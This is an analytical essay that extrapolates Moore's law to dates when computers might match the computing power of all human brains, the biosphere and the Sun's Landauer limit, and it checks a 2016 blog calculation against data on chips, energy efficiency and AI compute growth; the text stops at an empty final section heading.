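# Extrapolating Moore's law to the computing power of brains, human bodies, the biosphere and the Sun's thermodynamic limit

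## Computing power, Moore's law and the energy cost of a bit

The power of the world's computers has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Some forecasters extrapolate that growth to estimate when computers would match the computing power of natural systems such as the human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, did this for a single brain at a price that ordinary buyers could pay. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, extended the forecast to the whole human race. *How far can artificial intelligence go?* (2016), an unsigned web text referred to here as "the 2016 calculation", extends the forecasts to the biosphere and to the most computation that the Sun's energy could support, with dates that run into the 2100s.

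Four targets lie along an extrapolated Moore's law curve. The nearest is the combined computing power of all human brains. All human bodies are a much larger target because every cell carries out chemical steps that can be counted as computation, and the biosphere extends that count to every living thing. The furthest target is the solar limit, the greatest rate at which a computer running on the Sun's whole output could erase bits.

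Reaching the solar limit would take a Dyson sphere, a swarm or shell of collectors that captures most of a star's output. The idea comes from the physicist Freeman Dyson. Astronomers have looked for the infrared glow of such structures but had found none by 2021 (Centauri Dreams, *A Black Cloud of Computation*).

### What Moore counted

An integrated circuit, or chip, holds many electronic components on one piece of silicon. Gordon Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, asked how many components a chip should hold to minimize the cost of each. Adding components to a simple chip barely changes the cost of the silicon and the package, so the cost per component falls. Past some point, more of the finished chips are defective, and the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore observed that this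 number had roughly doubled every year, and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. He extrapolated from a line through only five points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

Ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, divided the growth into its sources. Since 1959 the area of the largest chips had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines had increased the density of components about 32-fold. Together these account for a factor of 640, but yearly doubling required about 65,000. The remaining factor of about 100 had to come from what Moore called circuit and device cleverness, mainly layouts that wasted less of the surface. Moore thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four, so the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the 1970s.

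The best-known version of Moore's law, a doubling every 18 months, appears in neither paper, and Moore later said, "I never said 18 months." Ilkka Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* traces how the law's meaning changed. Moore's 1975 paper had already switched from describing the cheapest chips to describing the most complex ones. In the 1980s writers began to give the doubling time for transistors as 18 months, and in the 1990s they applied the same figure to the power of processors and then to the computing power that a fixed sum buys.

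The popular rate of doubling every 18 months does not fit Intel's transistor counts. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,250 transistors, and its Pentium 4, in 2000, had 42 million. Tuomi calculates that the popular rate would have given the Pentium 4 about 1.4 billion more. Doubling every two years is off by only about 10 million.

So the one name now covers three quantities:

- **Components per chip**, which is what Moore counted.
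- **Price-performance**, the operations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. Moravec and Kurzweil both extrapolate this. Kurzweil is open about the change, writing that Moore's law narrowly concerns transistors on a chip and that speed per unit of cost is the better measure, since it also captures improvements in computer design. It also lets the curve start long before the chip, with the mechanical calculators of the 1890 US census.
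- **Global computing capacity**, the operations per second of all the world's computers together. The 2016 calculation extrapolates this, still under the name of Moore's law.

Global computing capacity can grow at quite a different rate from price-performance because it also depends on how much people spend on computers. Suppose that price-performance doubles every two years and spending doubles every six. Capacity then grows by 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 of a doubling each year, so it doubles every 18 months. If spending levels off, the doubling time of capacity rises back towards two years, even if price-performance keeps improving at the same rate. Capacity can also grow without technical progress if people build more machines. Past improvement in chips is therefore only partial evidence about growth in global capacity. Kurzweil accounts for growth in spending with a separate exponential.

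### Operations and FLOPs

An operation is one elementary step of computing, but sources define a step differently. Moravec counts instructions, the basic commands of a processor, in millions per second (MIPS). Kurzweil counts one calculation in the brain each time a connection between two nerve cells acts. The physicist Seth Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* probably uses the broadest definition, counting an operation whenever two particles interact.

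Scientific and AI computing is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. An instruction and a FLOP are similar amounts of computation. Grace (2015), writing for the forecasting project AI Impacts, equates 2.3 million MIPS with about a trillion FLOP/s, or roughly 2.3 instructions per FLOP.

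Even the work in a single FLOP depends on the precision, meaning the number of bits used to store each number, because longer numbers need bigger circuits. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that a lean circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors. If the number of transistors grows with the square of the number of bits, a 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. If a FLOP count omits the precision, the work it represents can therefore be uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

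### The heat cost of a lost bit

FLOPs are a natural unit for rating computers but a poor one for physical limits, because physics sets a minimum energy for losing information but not for a multiplication as such. *Designing Memory Bits with Dissipation lower than the Landauer's Bound* (2018) defines bit erasure as a step that leaves a memory bit at zero whatever its value was before. The earlier value can then no longer be recovered from the bit.

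The minimum follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Before the erasure the bit may be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. Its entropy, which measures the number of possible states on a logarithmic scale, has fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T that gain takes the form of heat, and the amount is at least

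kT ln 2 per erased bit.

This is the Landauer bound, after the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, who derived it in 1961. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, it is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Centauri Dreams gives the same value, in ergs, from a paper by the astronomers Greg Laughlin and Fred Adams. The T in the formula is the temperature at which the computer gets rid of its heat, so colder computers can erase more bits per joule. But the bound falls only in proportion to the temperature. Cooling from room temperature to that of liquid nitrogen lowers it by less than a factor of five, as Demaine, Lynch and colleagues note in *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016).

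Tolerating errors does not help much either. If an erasure fails with probability p, the bound drops to kT(ln 2 + p ln p + (1−p) ln(1−p)). A failure rate of one in a hundred, far too high for most computers, lowers the bound by about 8 per cent.

Switching a single logic gate in present chips takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules in the figures that Ho and colleagues collect, which is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times the bound. Much of the energy goes into moving information. Sending one bit across a chip takes about four times as much energy as a 16-bit FLOP. Chips also hold each bit as charge on a capacitor, and *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026) attributes the gap between the bound and the energy they use for erasure largely to the heat from discharging the capacitor.

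Erasing bits more slowly does not remove the gap. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) describes an experiment that erased bits in a silicon memory cell over an effectively infinite time and tracked the charge to a single electron. The erasure still did not reach the bound, and it became less efficient as it was made more reliable. This result applies to the kind of cell used in ordinary computer memory and leaves open what other devices could do.

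The bound applies only to steps that lose information. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle go below it.

### How many bits to a FLOP

To compare a computer's FLOP/s with a limit in erasures per second, we need to know how many bits a FLOP erases, which depends on the circuit.

An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, so the inputs are lost unless a copy is stored elsewhere. Demaine and colleagues define the loss as log₂ of the ratio of possible inputs to possible outputs, which for an AND gate is log₂(4/2), or one bit. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses nothing, because the output reveals the input. Adding one number to another in place also loses nothing, because subtraction undoes it. Overwriting a 64-bit number can lose all 64 bits. Each of these might count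 as "an operation", even though they lose different amounts of information.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that a FLOP on 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits, because two 8-bit numbers go in and only one comes out, which loses 8 bits, and the intermediate steps lose a few more. With Forethought's rounded figure of 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, the maximum is 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Laughlin instead assumes about 100 bit operations per FLOP, each using at least kT ln 2 of energy, which makes the maximum about ten times lower.

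Both figures are assumptions, not measurements. Forethought's is for an ideal machine, and the group calls it a rough ballpark. Laughlin's makes more allowance for the workings of a real machine, but it counts bit operations, some of which need not erase anything.

Transistor counts suggest that practical machines need more. Ho and colleagues estimate that an efficient chip would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit FLOP. The low figure is for a bare 300-transistor multiplier with a tenth of its transistors switching at a time, and the high one includes control circuits, with nearly everything switching. Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI data centres, has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit FLOP it completes in a clock cycle. Many of those transistors serve other purposes or sit idle, and a switching transistor does not necessarily erase a bit, so these numbers are a guide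 to overhead and not a third conversion.

The 2016 calculation needs a conversion of this kind but does not include one. It uses the abbreviation OPS for both the operations per second of existing computers and the bit writes per second that the Sun could power.

### From a growth rate to a date

The dating itself takes one line of arithmetic:

year = starting year + doubling time × log₂(target / starting level)

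The logarithm gives the number of doublings between the starting level and the target. In an invented example, a stock of computers performs 10²¹ FLOP/s in 2020, and its computing power doubles every two years. A target of 10²⁴ FLOP/s is 1,000 times the starting level. Reaching it takes very nearly 10 doublings, or 20 years, so the date is 2040.

If the target is ten times higher, reaching it takes another 3.3 doublings and the date moves to about 2047. If the doubling time is three years instead of two, the date moves to 2050. A tenfold error in the target or the starting level shifts the date by the same few years however distant the target is. Kurzweil therefore argues that even an estimate of the brain's computing power that is wrong by orders of magnitude would shift the forecast by relatively few years. The effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the length of the forecast,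 so it shifts a date 140 years away more than one 20 years away. The formula also holds only if the doubling time stays constant until the target is reached.

The starting level and the target level must be in the same unit, or the extrapolated date will be wrong. Treating a limit in bit erasures as FLOPs overstates the target by a factor of 10 on Forethought's conversion and 100 on Laughlin's. With an 18-month doubling time, that makes the date 5 or 10 years too late.

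Estimates of when ordinary processors will reach the Landauer bound depend on how many bits each computation is assumed to discard. For an Intel chip with 4.3 billion transistors, Demaine and colleagues considered a range from 64 bits, the size of the number that the computation overwrites, to 4.3 billion bits, one for every transistor. They thought the true figure was probably somewhere in between. The two assumptions are 26 doublings apart, so at their doubling time of 1.57 years for energy efficiency, the choice between them moves the date by 41 years.

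## How a starting level and a doubling time yield the dates 2045, 2085 and 2160

The calculation comes from *How far can artificial intelligence go?*, posted on an anonymous blog on 26 January 2016. The post gives the dates for the biosphere and the solar limit in one bracketed sentence, as "a naive extrapolation of Moore's Law". It shows no working for either date, but it gives nearly all the inputs, so readers can redo the sums.

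The author's identity is uncertain. The blog may have copied the text from elsewhere, and no signed original has been found. One candidate is Matt Mahoney, who develops data-compression software based on neural networks. *The Future of AI* (Mahoney, 2025) describes a singularity in much the same words as the 2016 text, saying that an AI smarter than humans could do what humans did and build a smarter one, "only faster". This is weak evidence because many people have described the idea this way, and the essay contains none of the three dates.

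### The inputs

The starting level of 10¹⁹ operations per second for all the world's computers in early 2016 is based on "several billion computers and phones". If there were four billion devices, each would perform 2.5 billion operations per second, or about one per clock tick of a typical processor. Many devices then had several processor cores and a graphics chip, which together do much more than one operation per tick, so 10¹⁹ is probably too low.

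The author uses a doubling time of 1.5 years for operations per second, memory and network bandwidth, and writes that this rate has held since the early 20th century. The physicist Seth Lloyd gave the same rate in a 2000 article, but only for the previous half-century. In a passage quoted in Edge's *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?* (2001), Lloyd called the trend "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature" and saw no particular reason for it to continue.

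One way to test a growth rate is to extrapolate it backwards. MIT Technology Review's *Moore's Law and the Origin of Life* (2013) gives two examples where this works quite well. Transistor counts extrapolate back to the 1960s, when the first chips were made. The number of scientific publications, which doubles about every 15 years, extrapolates back to about 1710, in Isaac Newton's lifetime.

The 2016 calculation passes this test for the past half-century but not for the period before it. Extrapolated back from 10¹⁹ operations per second in 2016, the curve gives about 10⁹ in 1966. In *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs*, the economist Brad DeLong (2026) counts a few dozen machines in 1966 equivalent to the CDC 6600, which managed up to three million FLOP/s, and a few hundred lesser mainframes. The large machines alone total roughly 10⁸ FLOP/s, which is fairly close given that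 the curve spans ten orders of magnitude between 1966 and 2016.

Extended back to 1921, though, the curve gives one operation per second for the whole world, which a few clerks with adding machines could have matched. Growth before the 1960s must therefore have been slower than a doubling every 1.5 years. Kurzweil allows for this with "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate rises over time, while the 2016 calculation keeps the rate fixed.

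The target for brains is a product of three round numbers:

10¹⁰ brains × 10¹⁴ connections per brain × 100 signals per second = 10²⁶ operations per second

This implies that one brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second. By the same numbers, the world's computers together passed one brain in about 2001 and equaled a thousand brains in 2016. Replacing the figure of ten billion people with the actual 2016 population, about 7.4 billion, brings the date forward by only eight months.

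For the biosphere, the author gives a total of 10⁵⁰ molecular operations, mostly copying RNA and assembling amino acids, over the 10¹⁷ seconds since life began. Dividing the total by the time gives an average of 10³³ operations per second. This is also the present rate, because the author assumes that the quantity of DNA has always been the same as today.

Two other figures in the text confirm that the author meant 10³³. A computer at the solar limit could supposedly simulate this history 10¹⁵ times faster than it happened, and 10⁴⁸ divided by 10¹⁵ is 10³³. The author also puts the solar limit 75 years after the biosphere, which is 50 doublings at 1.5 years each, or again a factor of about 10¹⁵. Neither figure is independent evidence of how much the biosphere computes, since all three calculations use the same estimate.

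The solar limit is 10⁴⁸ bit writes per second, for a computer that gives off its heat at 4 K.

### The dates that follow

Putting these inputs into the formula gives:

- **All human brains:** the target is 10⁷ times the starting level. That takes 23.3 doublings, or 34.9 years, so the date is about 2051.
- **The biosphere:** the target is 10¹⁴ times the starting level. That takes 46.5 doublings, or 69.8 years, so the date is late 2085.
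- **The solar limit:** the target is 10²⁹ times the starting level. That takes 96.3 doublings, or 144.5 years, so the date is 2160.

The dates for the biosphere and the solar limit match those in the text. The date for brains is about six years later than the mid-2040s.

The three targets are in different units: signals between nerve cells, molecular copying steps and bit writes. The kind of operation counted in the 10¹⁹ for existing computers is not specified.

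The 2016 calculation gives no date for all human bodies, and nobody seems to have published one using this method. The formula can produce a date from any estimate of the bodies' total computing power. A total of 10³⁰ operations per second, for example, would give 2071, and any total between those for brains and the biosphere gives a date between 2051 and 2086. The calculation also leaves out light-speed delays.

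### Why brains come out at 2051 instead of 2045

The 2016 text attributes the mid-2040s date to Kurzweil and does not derive it. The figures in its next paragraph do not quite support the date. Capacity is expected to grow by six orders of magnitude in 30 years, which is correct for 20 doublings, but that brings the world's computers to only 10²⁵ operations per second in 2046, a tenth of the figure for the brains.

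The text puts the world's memory at 10²² bits and the requirement for all brains at 10²⁶, a difference of only four orders of magnitude, so memory would be sufficient in about 2036. Neither this calculation nor the one for operations gives a date in the mid-2040s, which fall between the two results. The text gives no figures for network bandwidth.

The text also gives a slightly lower estimate of the brain's computing power, "several petaflops" per person, where a petaflop is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At three petaflops each, ten billion brains would total 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Computing power would reach that level in about 2048, if the 10¹⁹ starting operations are also FLOPs.

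It would not take much to get to 2045. Any one of these changes would do it, with the other inputs left alone:

- a starting level of 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second instead of 10¹⁹
- a brain worth 6.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second instead of 10¹⁶
- a doubling time of 15 months instead of 18

The first of these is a factor of 15, which is well within the uncertainty of a starting level based on "several billion computers and phones". So the mid-2040s could still be a reasonable extrapolation, but the 2016 inputs give a different date.

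*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's best-known prediction for 2045, that merging with AI will multiply "our effective intelligence" a billionfold. This is a much stronger claim than that computers will match all human brains. If we crudely read it as a billion times the computing power of all human brains, the 2016 inputs would put it in about 2096.

Kurzweil also expected faster growth. According to a timeline of his predictions in the German trade publication Computerwoche, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2020 and a computer 1,000 times more powerful than the human brain by 2030. If one brain is worth 10¹⁶, as in the 2016 calculation, this is a thousandfold improvement in ten years, or one doubling a year. These figures measure price-performance, not global computing capacity, but if capacity grew that fast from 10¹⁹ in 2016, it would match all brains in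 2039. The 2016 text therefore seems to combine a date from Kurzweil with a slower growth rate than his.

### How much each input matters

With an 18-month doubling time, a tenfold error in the starting level or a target shifts the projected date by 1.5 × log₂ 10 ≈ 5 years. An error in the doubling time changes the interval between 2016 and each date proportionally.

| Inputs | All human brains | Biosphere | Solar limit |
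|---|---|---|---|
| As in the 2016 calculation | 2051 | 2086 | 2160 |
| Starting level ten times higher | 2046 | 2081 | 2155 |
| Starting level ten times lower, or target ten times higher | 2056 | 2091 | 2165 |
| Doubling every year | 2039 | 2062 | 2112 |
| Doubling every 2 years | 2062 | 2109 | 2209 |
| Doubling every 3 years | 2086 | 2155 | 2305 |

More recent figures for the starting level shift the dates by only a few years. DeLong guesses that the world's computers perform perhaps 10²² operations per second in 2026, ten times what the 2016 calculation gives for that year. Restarting the formula from that guess gives 2046 for brains, 2081 for the biosphere and about 2155 for the solar limit. The guess is very rough, but if it is ten times too high, the formula gives the original dates again.

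The date for the solar limit also changes little when the estimate of the limit changes. *The theoretical computational limit of the solar system* gives a limit of 1.47 × 10⁴⁹ bits per second, nearly 15 times the figure in the 2016 calculation, assuming that the computer gives off its heat at 2.73 K. This higher limit moves the date from 2160 to 2166. Part of the difference between the two limits seems to come from an error in the 2016 text, because its own values for the Sun's power and the temperature give about 10⁴⁹ bits per second when put into the Landauer bound.

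The choice of target matters most for the biosphere, because estimates of its computing power differ so much. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) quotes a paper that puts the biosphere's computation about 10⁶ times above that of artificial devices. The 2016 calculation's numbers imply a gap of about 10¹³ times in 2021. If the smaller gap is right, computers doubling every 1.5 years would match the biosphere in about 2051 instead of 2085. The 2016 inputs also give 2051 as the year computers match all human brains.

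The time between two targets depends only on their ratio and the doubling time, so an error in the starting level doesn't affect it. The solar limit is 10²² times the brain target, so it comes 110 years later whatever the world's computers could do in 2016. *The theoretical computational limit of the solar system* gives a higher limit, but that limit is also 10²² times its figure for the computing ability of all living humans, so the interval is again 110 years.

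The doubling time is the most important input for the distant dates. If it were 10 per cent longer, or about 20 months, the date for brains would be three and a half years later, the date for the biosphere seven years later and the date for the solar limit more than 14 years later. Raising the solar target would cause the same delay only if the target were about 800 times as high. A doubling time of two years, the usual figure for transistors on a chip, would delay the date for brains by about 11 years and the date for the solar limit by nearly 50.

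A constant doubling time is also a much stronger assumption for 2160 than for 2051. At 1.5 years each, about 33 doublings took place between 1966 and 2016. From 2016, matching all brains takes another 23 doublings, while reaching the solar limit takes 96, nearly three times as many as in those 50 years. Forethought notes that progress could slow long before physical limits, for example through diminishing returns or regulation. If the doubling time stayed at 1.5 years until 2051 and then lengthened to three, the date for brains would not change, but the date for the biosphere would move to about 2121 and the date for the solar limit to about 2270.

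## The growth trend and what drives it

The distant dates depend mostly on the doubling time, but the 2016 calculation cites no data for its 18-month figure. Data exist for three quantities, which have grown at different rates: the total capacity of the world's computers, computing performance per dollar, and the stock of AI chips.

### All the world's computers

Hilbert and López (2012) describe how they took an inventory of the world's capacity to store, communicate and compute information from 1986 to 2007. They rated computers by the instructions per second that the hardware could carry out, whether or not anyone was using it. In 2007 the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second, and that capacity had been growing by 58 per cent a year. At that rate it doubles every 18 months, the same doubling time used in the 2016 calculation.

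The inventory fits the 2016 starting level less well. If growth stayed at 58 per cent a year for the eight years after the inventory ended, general-purpose computers would have passed 10¹⁹ instructions per second in 2008 and reached about 3 × 10²⁰ by the start of 2016. The 2016 starting level would then be about 30 times too low, which would make every date about seven years too late. The date for all human brains would move from 2051 to about 2044, which matches the mid-2040s date that the 2016 text took from Kurzweil.

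Memory and communication grew much more slowly than computing. Stored information increased by 23 per cent a year and two-way telecommunication by 28 per cent, so they doubled about every 3.3 and 2.8 years. The 2016 calculation uses a doubling time of 18 months for both. Its starting figure for memory, 10²² bits, agrees well with the inventory. At the measured growth rate, however, the world's memory would match that of all human brains in about 2060 instead of 2036, so memory would be the last requirement met rather than the first.

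### What a dollar buys

The longest data series measure price-performance. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers across the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus also found a major break in the trend, around the Second World War.

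Kurzweil expected the acceleration to continue, and the formula he fitted to the data implies a doubling time of about 11 months by 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the hardware behind AI, measured much slower growth. It divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them, adjusted for inflation. From 2023 to the end of 2025 this ratio grew by 49 per cent a year, doubling every 1.7 years (90 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years).

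Three years is a short period for such a trend, and the growth was uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But a longer comparison gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance. That makes it 37 times more cost-effective, a doubling every 1.7 years over nine years.

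Kurzweil predicted that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for one brain. In late 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second, roughly a hundredth of that. Inflation since 2001 explains less than a factor of two of the gap. The price covers only the chips, and including the servers and buildings around them would widen the gap.

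### The stock of AI chips

AI chips come in many types, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 by comparing their peak rates of 8-bit operations. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's peak rate as 1,979 teraFLOP/s, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. According to Epoch AI, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. Together, the 20 million can perform about 4 × 10²² 8-bit operations per second at peak.

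This stock has grown at about twice the rate assumed for computers in general in the 2016 calculation. In the newest estimate, from October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power sold each quarter, which adds to the stock, has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, during the rush that followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold.

If sales grow at a steady rate and few chips are retired, the stock of chips eventually grows at the same rate as sales. The boom of 2023 delayed this convergence, and the stock still tripled in 2025. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* put the past year's growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold. An earlier Epoch AI estimate that included the boom was higher, at 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or a doubling every seven months. For Nvidia chips alone, Epoch AI found growth of 2.3-fold a year since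 2019, or a doubling every ten months.

The H100-equivalent is based on chips' rated peak performance. Epoch AI counts chips from five large designers, including some not yet installed in a data centre, and most of its estimates have an uncertainty range of about a factor of two. Peak operations also leave out memory and communication between chips, which often limit AI systems. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Jason Li, 2026) uses an index that includes both. On this index, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

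### Slower transistors, more chips

AI chips multiplied while transistors were improving more slowly than before. For decades, transistors had become faster each time they shrank. Engineers could also lower the voltage each time, so a square millimetre of silicon gave off about the same heat even though it held more transistors switching more often. This stopped working in the mid-2000s because at still lower voltages transistors leak too much current when they are off, and clock speeds have risen little since.

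The energy used by simple arithmetic also shows the slowdown. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, counts each bit of a result as one operation, so a 32-bit addition used about 3 femtojoules (3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) per operation on the 45-nanometre chips of about 2008 and 0.9 femtojoules on the 7-nanometre chips of about 2018. Energy efficiency therefore improved a little over threefold in a decade, compared with more than 30-fold at the average rate since 1950.

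Designers of AI chips also raised performance by giving much of the silicon to circuits that only multiply and add, and by using numbers with fewer bits. Halving the bits per number usually doubles the operations per second, and 8-bit numbers are now common in training and running AI models.

They also let each chip draw more power. Epoch AI's chip data imply that an H100 performs about 3.2 times as many 8-bit operations per second as its predecessor, the A100, and draws up to 700 watts instead of 400. The extra power accounts for a factor of 1.75, and better efficiency accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

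Most of the growth, however, came from spending. In Epoch AI's price data, spending on AI chips rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a 16-fold increase. Performance per dollar rose only 2.5-fold. Together these increased the computing power sold per quarter 40-fold, with four doublings from spending and 1.3 from performance per dollar. The early data cover fewer manufacturers, so the true growth in spending was probably somewhat lower.

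### The 2016 calculation after almost eleven years

A doubling every 18 months from 10¹⁹ operations per second in January 2016 gives 1.5 × 10²¹ in late 2026. Lloyd and Reilly, in a 2025 estimate, put the world's computers at between 10²⁰ and 10²² operations per second, with the forecast near the middle of the range. AI chips alone exceed the forecast:

| Estimate | What it counts | Operations per second | Multiple of the forecast |
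|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 calculation, for late 2026 | unspecified operations, all computers | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1 |
| Lloyd and Reilly, 2025 | operations, all computers | 10²⁰ to 10²² | 0.07 to 7 |
| Hilbert and López's trend, extended to the end of 2026 | instructions, general-purpose computers | 4 × 10²² | about 25 |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | peak 8-bit operations, AI chips | 4 × 10²² | about 25 |
| The same chips, converted by number length | 64-bit operations, AI chips | 5 × 10²¹ | about 3 |

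If the stock of AI chips grew about 2.6-fold during 2026, it now performs about 10²³ 8-bit operations per second, nearly 70 times the forecast for all computers.

The unit makes a large difference. The 2016 text seems to refer to ordinary processors, which work on numbers of 32 or 64 bits, and an 8-bit operation involves much less work. The last row of the table divides by eight to allow for this. The result still overstates what AI chips could do with long numbers, because their makers devote little silicon to them. Other estimates need a conversion in the same direction. Greg Laughlin's *Bit operations* (2023) puts the whole Earth at about 10²² bit operations per second, which is only about 10²⁰ FLOP/s at the 100 bit operations per FLOP that Laughlin assumes elsewhere.

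So the forecast for 2026 was probably too low, or at least not too high. The 2016 curve puts the arrival of late 2025's AI chips in 2034 if we count 8-bit operations, or in about 2029 if we convert them to 64-bit operations.

This supports the 18-month doubling time less strongly than it seems to, because the starting level was probably wrong too. If the world had 3 × 10²⁰ operations per second in early 2016, as the inventory suggests, then growth to 4 × 10²² by the end of 2025 means a doubling every 17 months, while growth to 5 × 10²¹ means a doubling every two and a half years. The lower estimate leaves out all phones and personal computers, so the real doubling time was probably shorter than two and a half years. But we cannot distinguish a doubling time of 18 months from one of two years using ten years of data unless we settle what counts as an operation.

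### Power and efficiency

Operations per second are joules per second multiplied by operations per joule, so

capacity = power × energy efficiency.

As with price-performance and spending, the doublings of the two factors add up.

Gurses calculates that the energy used per logic operation, including losses in generating and delivering electricity, has fallen by 11.7 orders of magnitude since 1950, halving about every 1.9 years. Making the parts smaller accounts for about five of those orders, and other causes account for the rest, which is more than half of the improvement.

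Supercomputers have improved at nearly the same rate. Using the Top500 list of the fastest machines, Laughlin found that their efficiency grew about 1,000-fold in 20 years, doubling every two years. The combined speed of the top ten grew slightly less than 10,000-fold over the same period, so most of the gain came from efficiency, and their power consumption must have grown slightly less than tenfold.

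In AI, unlike in supercomputers, increased power use has contributed more to growth than efficiency has, because companies have rapidly plugged in more chips. OpenAI is the only leading AI company that has published its computing capacity over time in gigawatts. That capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, while its computing power grew about 17-fold by Epoch AI's estimate. Power therefore contributed a factor of 9.5 and efficiency a factor of 1.8. Efficiency doubled about every 2.4 years, which is no faster than in supercomputers.

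They could do this because AI started from a small share of the world's energy. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the chips in Epoch AI's database needed over 10 gigawatts. Gurses puts the average electricity use of all data centres in 2025 at 55 gigawatts. The fuel and other energy used to generate that electricity made up 0.7 per cent of humanity's energy supply.

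Forethought estimated in 2025 that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity and that this share could perhaps rise 100-fold. If their power use tripled every year, as OpenAI's did, that rise would take a little over four years. After that, AI could grow only as fast as the electricity supply and any remaining efficiency gains allowed.

### How much efficiency is left

Present chip technology, known as CMOS, has the nearest limit. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that CMOS chips could become about 200 times more efficient, and Forethought uses their figure. If efficiency doubled every two years, chips would reach this limit in about 15 years, around 2040. On the 2016 inputs, the world's computers would not match all human brains in operations per second until about 2051.

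A different kind of device could extend the trend from there to the Landauer bound. Forethought puts today's chips at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule and the most efficient possible irreversible computer at 3 × 10¹⁹, a gap of about 6.5 orders of magnitude. If efficiency doubled every two years, chips would close the gap in the late 2060s. Laughlin's extrapolation of the supercomputer trend reaches the bound in about 2073.

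The size of the gap depends on where we measure the energy. At its maximum power, an H100 performs 2.8 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule. An AI data centre draws roughly twice the power of its chips alone, so one full of H100s is about 7.3 orders of magnitude from Forethought's limit. In the industry roadmap that Gurses uses, a single switching event in a fast 2023 logic circuit takes 0.65 femtojoules, which is 5.4 orders of magnitude above the bound at room temperature. At the supercomputer rate, these two starting points give dates about 13 years apart.

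Making parts still smaller does not lower the Landauer bound, and eventually it can increase the energy a switch uses. Confining a particle of mass m to a length l takes an energy of about ħ²/2ml², where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, so halving the length quadruples the energy. For an electron, this energy exceeds the room-temperature Landauer bound below about 1.5 nanometres. At 0.2 nanometres, roughly the size of an atom, it is about 50 times the bound. A switch that dissipates this energy each time it operates would be less efficient than a larger one. Gurses treats the formula as a model, and it sets no minimum for a device that recovers the energy.

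Once irreversible computers reach the bound, their efficiency is constant at a given temperature, and capacity can grow only by using more power. Doubling capacity every 18 months would then require doubling the power every 18 months. Forethought thinks the power for AI chips could grow by about five orders of magnitude on Earth, if the chips took a larger share of electricity and people captured far more sunlight. At one doubling every 18 months, power would grow by that much in about 25 years.

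The two kinds of growth can also happen together. Gains in efficiency and Earth-based power could raise computing power by about 11.5 orders of magnitude from its 2025 level. If computing power doubled every 18 months, it would reach that limit in 57 years, in the early 2080s. The solar limit is much further off, and computers would need most of the Sun's energy to reach it.

Reversible computing is the exception because it has no minimum energy per logical step. As Gurses describes it, a reversible computer dissipates the Landauer minimum energy only for the bits it erases, such as errors and old outputs, plus an amount that shrinks as the logic runs more slowly. Saving energy this way therefore requires slower circuits, and a machine whose circuits run ten times more slowly needs ten times as many of them for the same capacity.

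### Will new technologies keep the exponential going?

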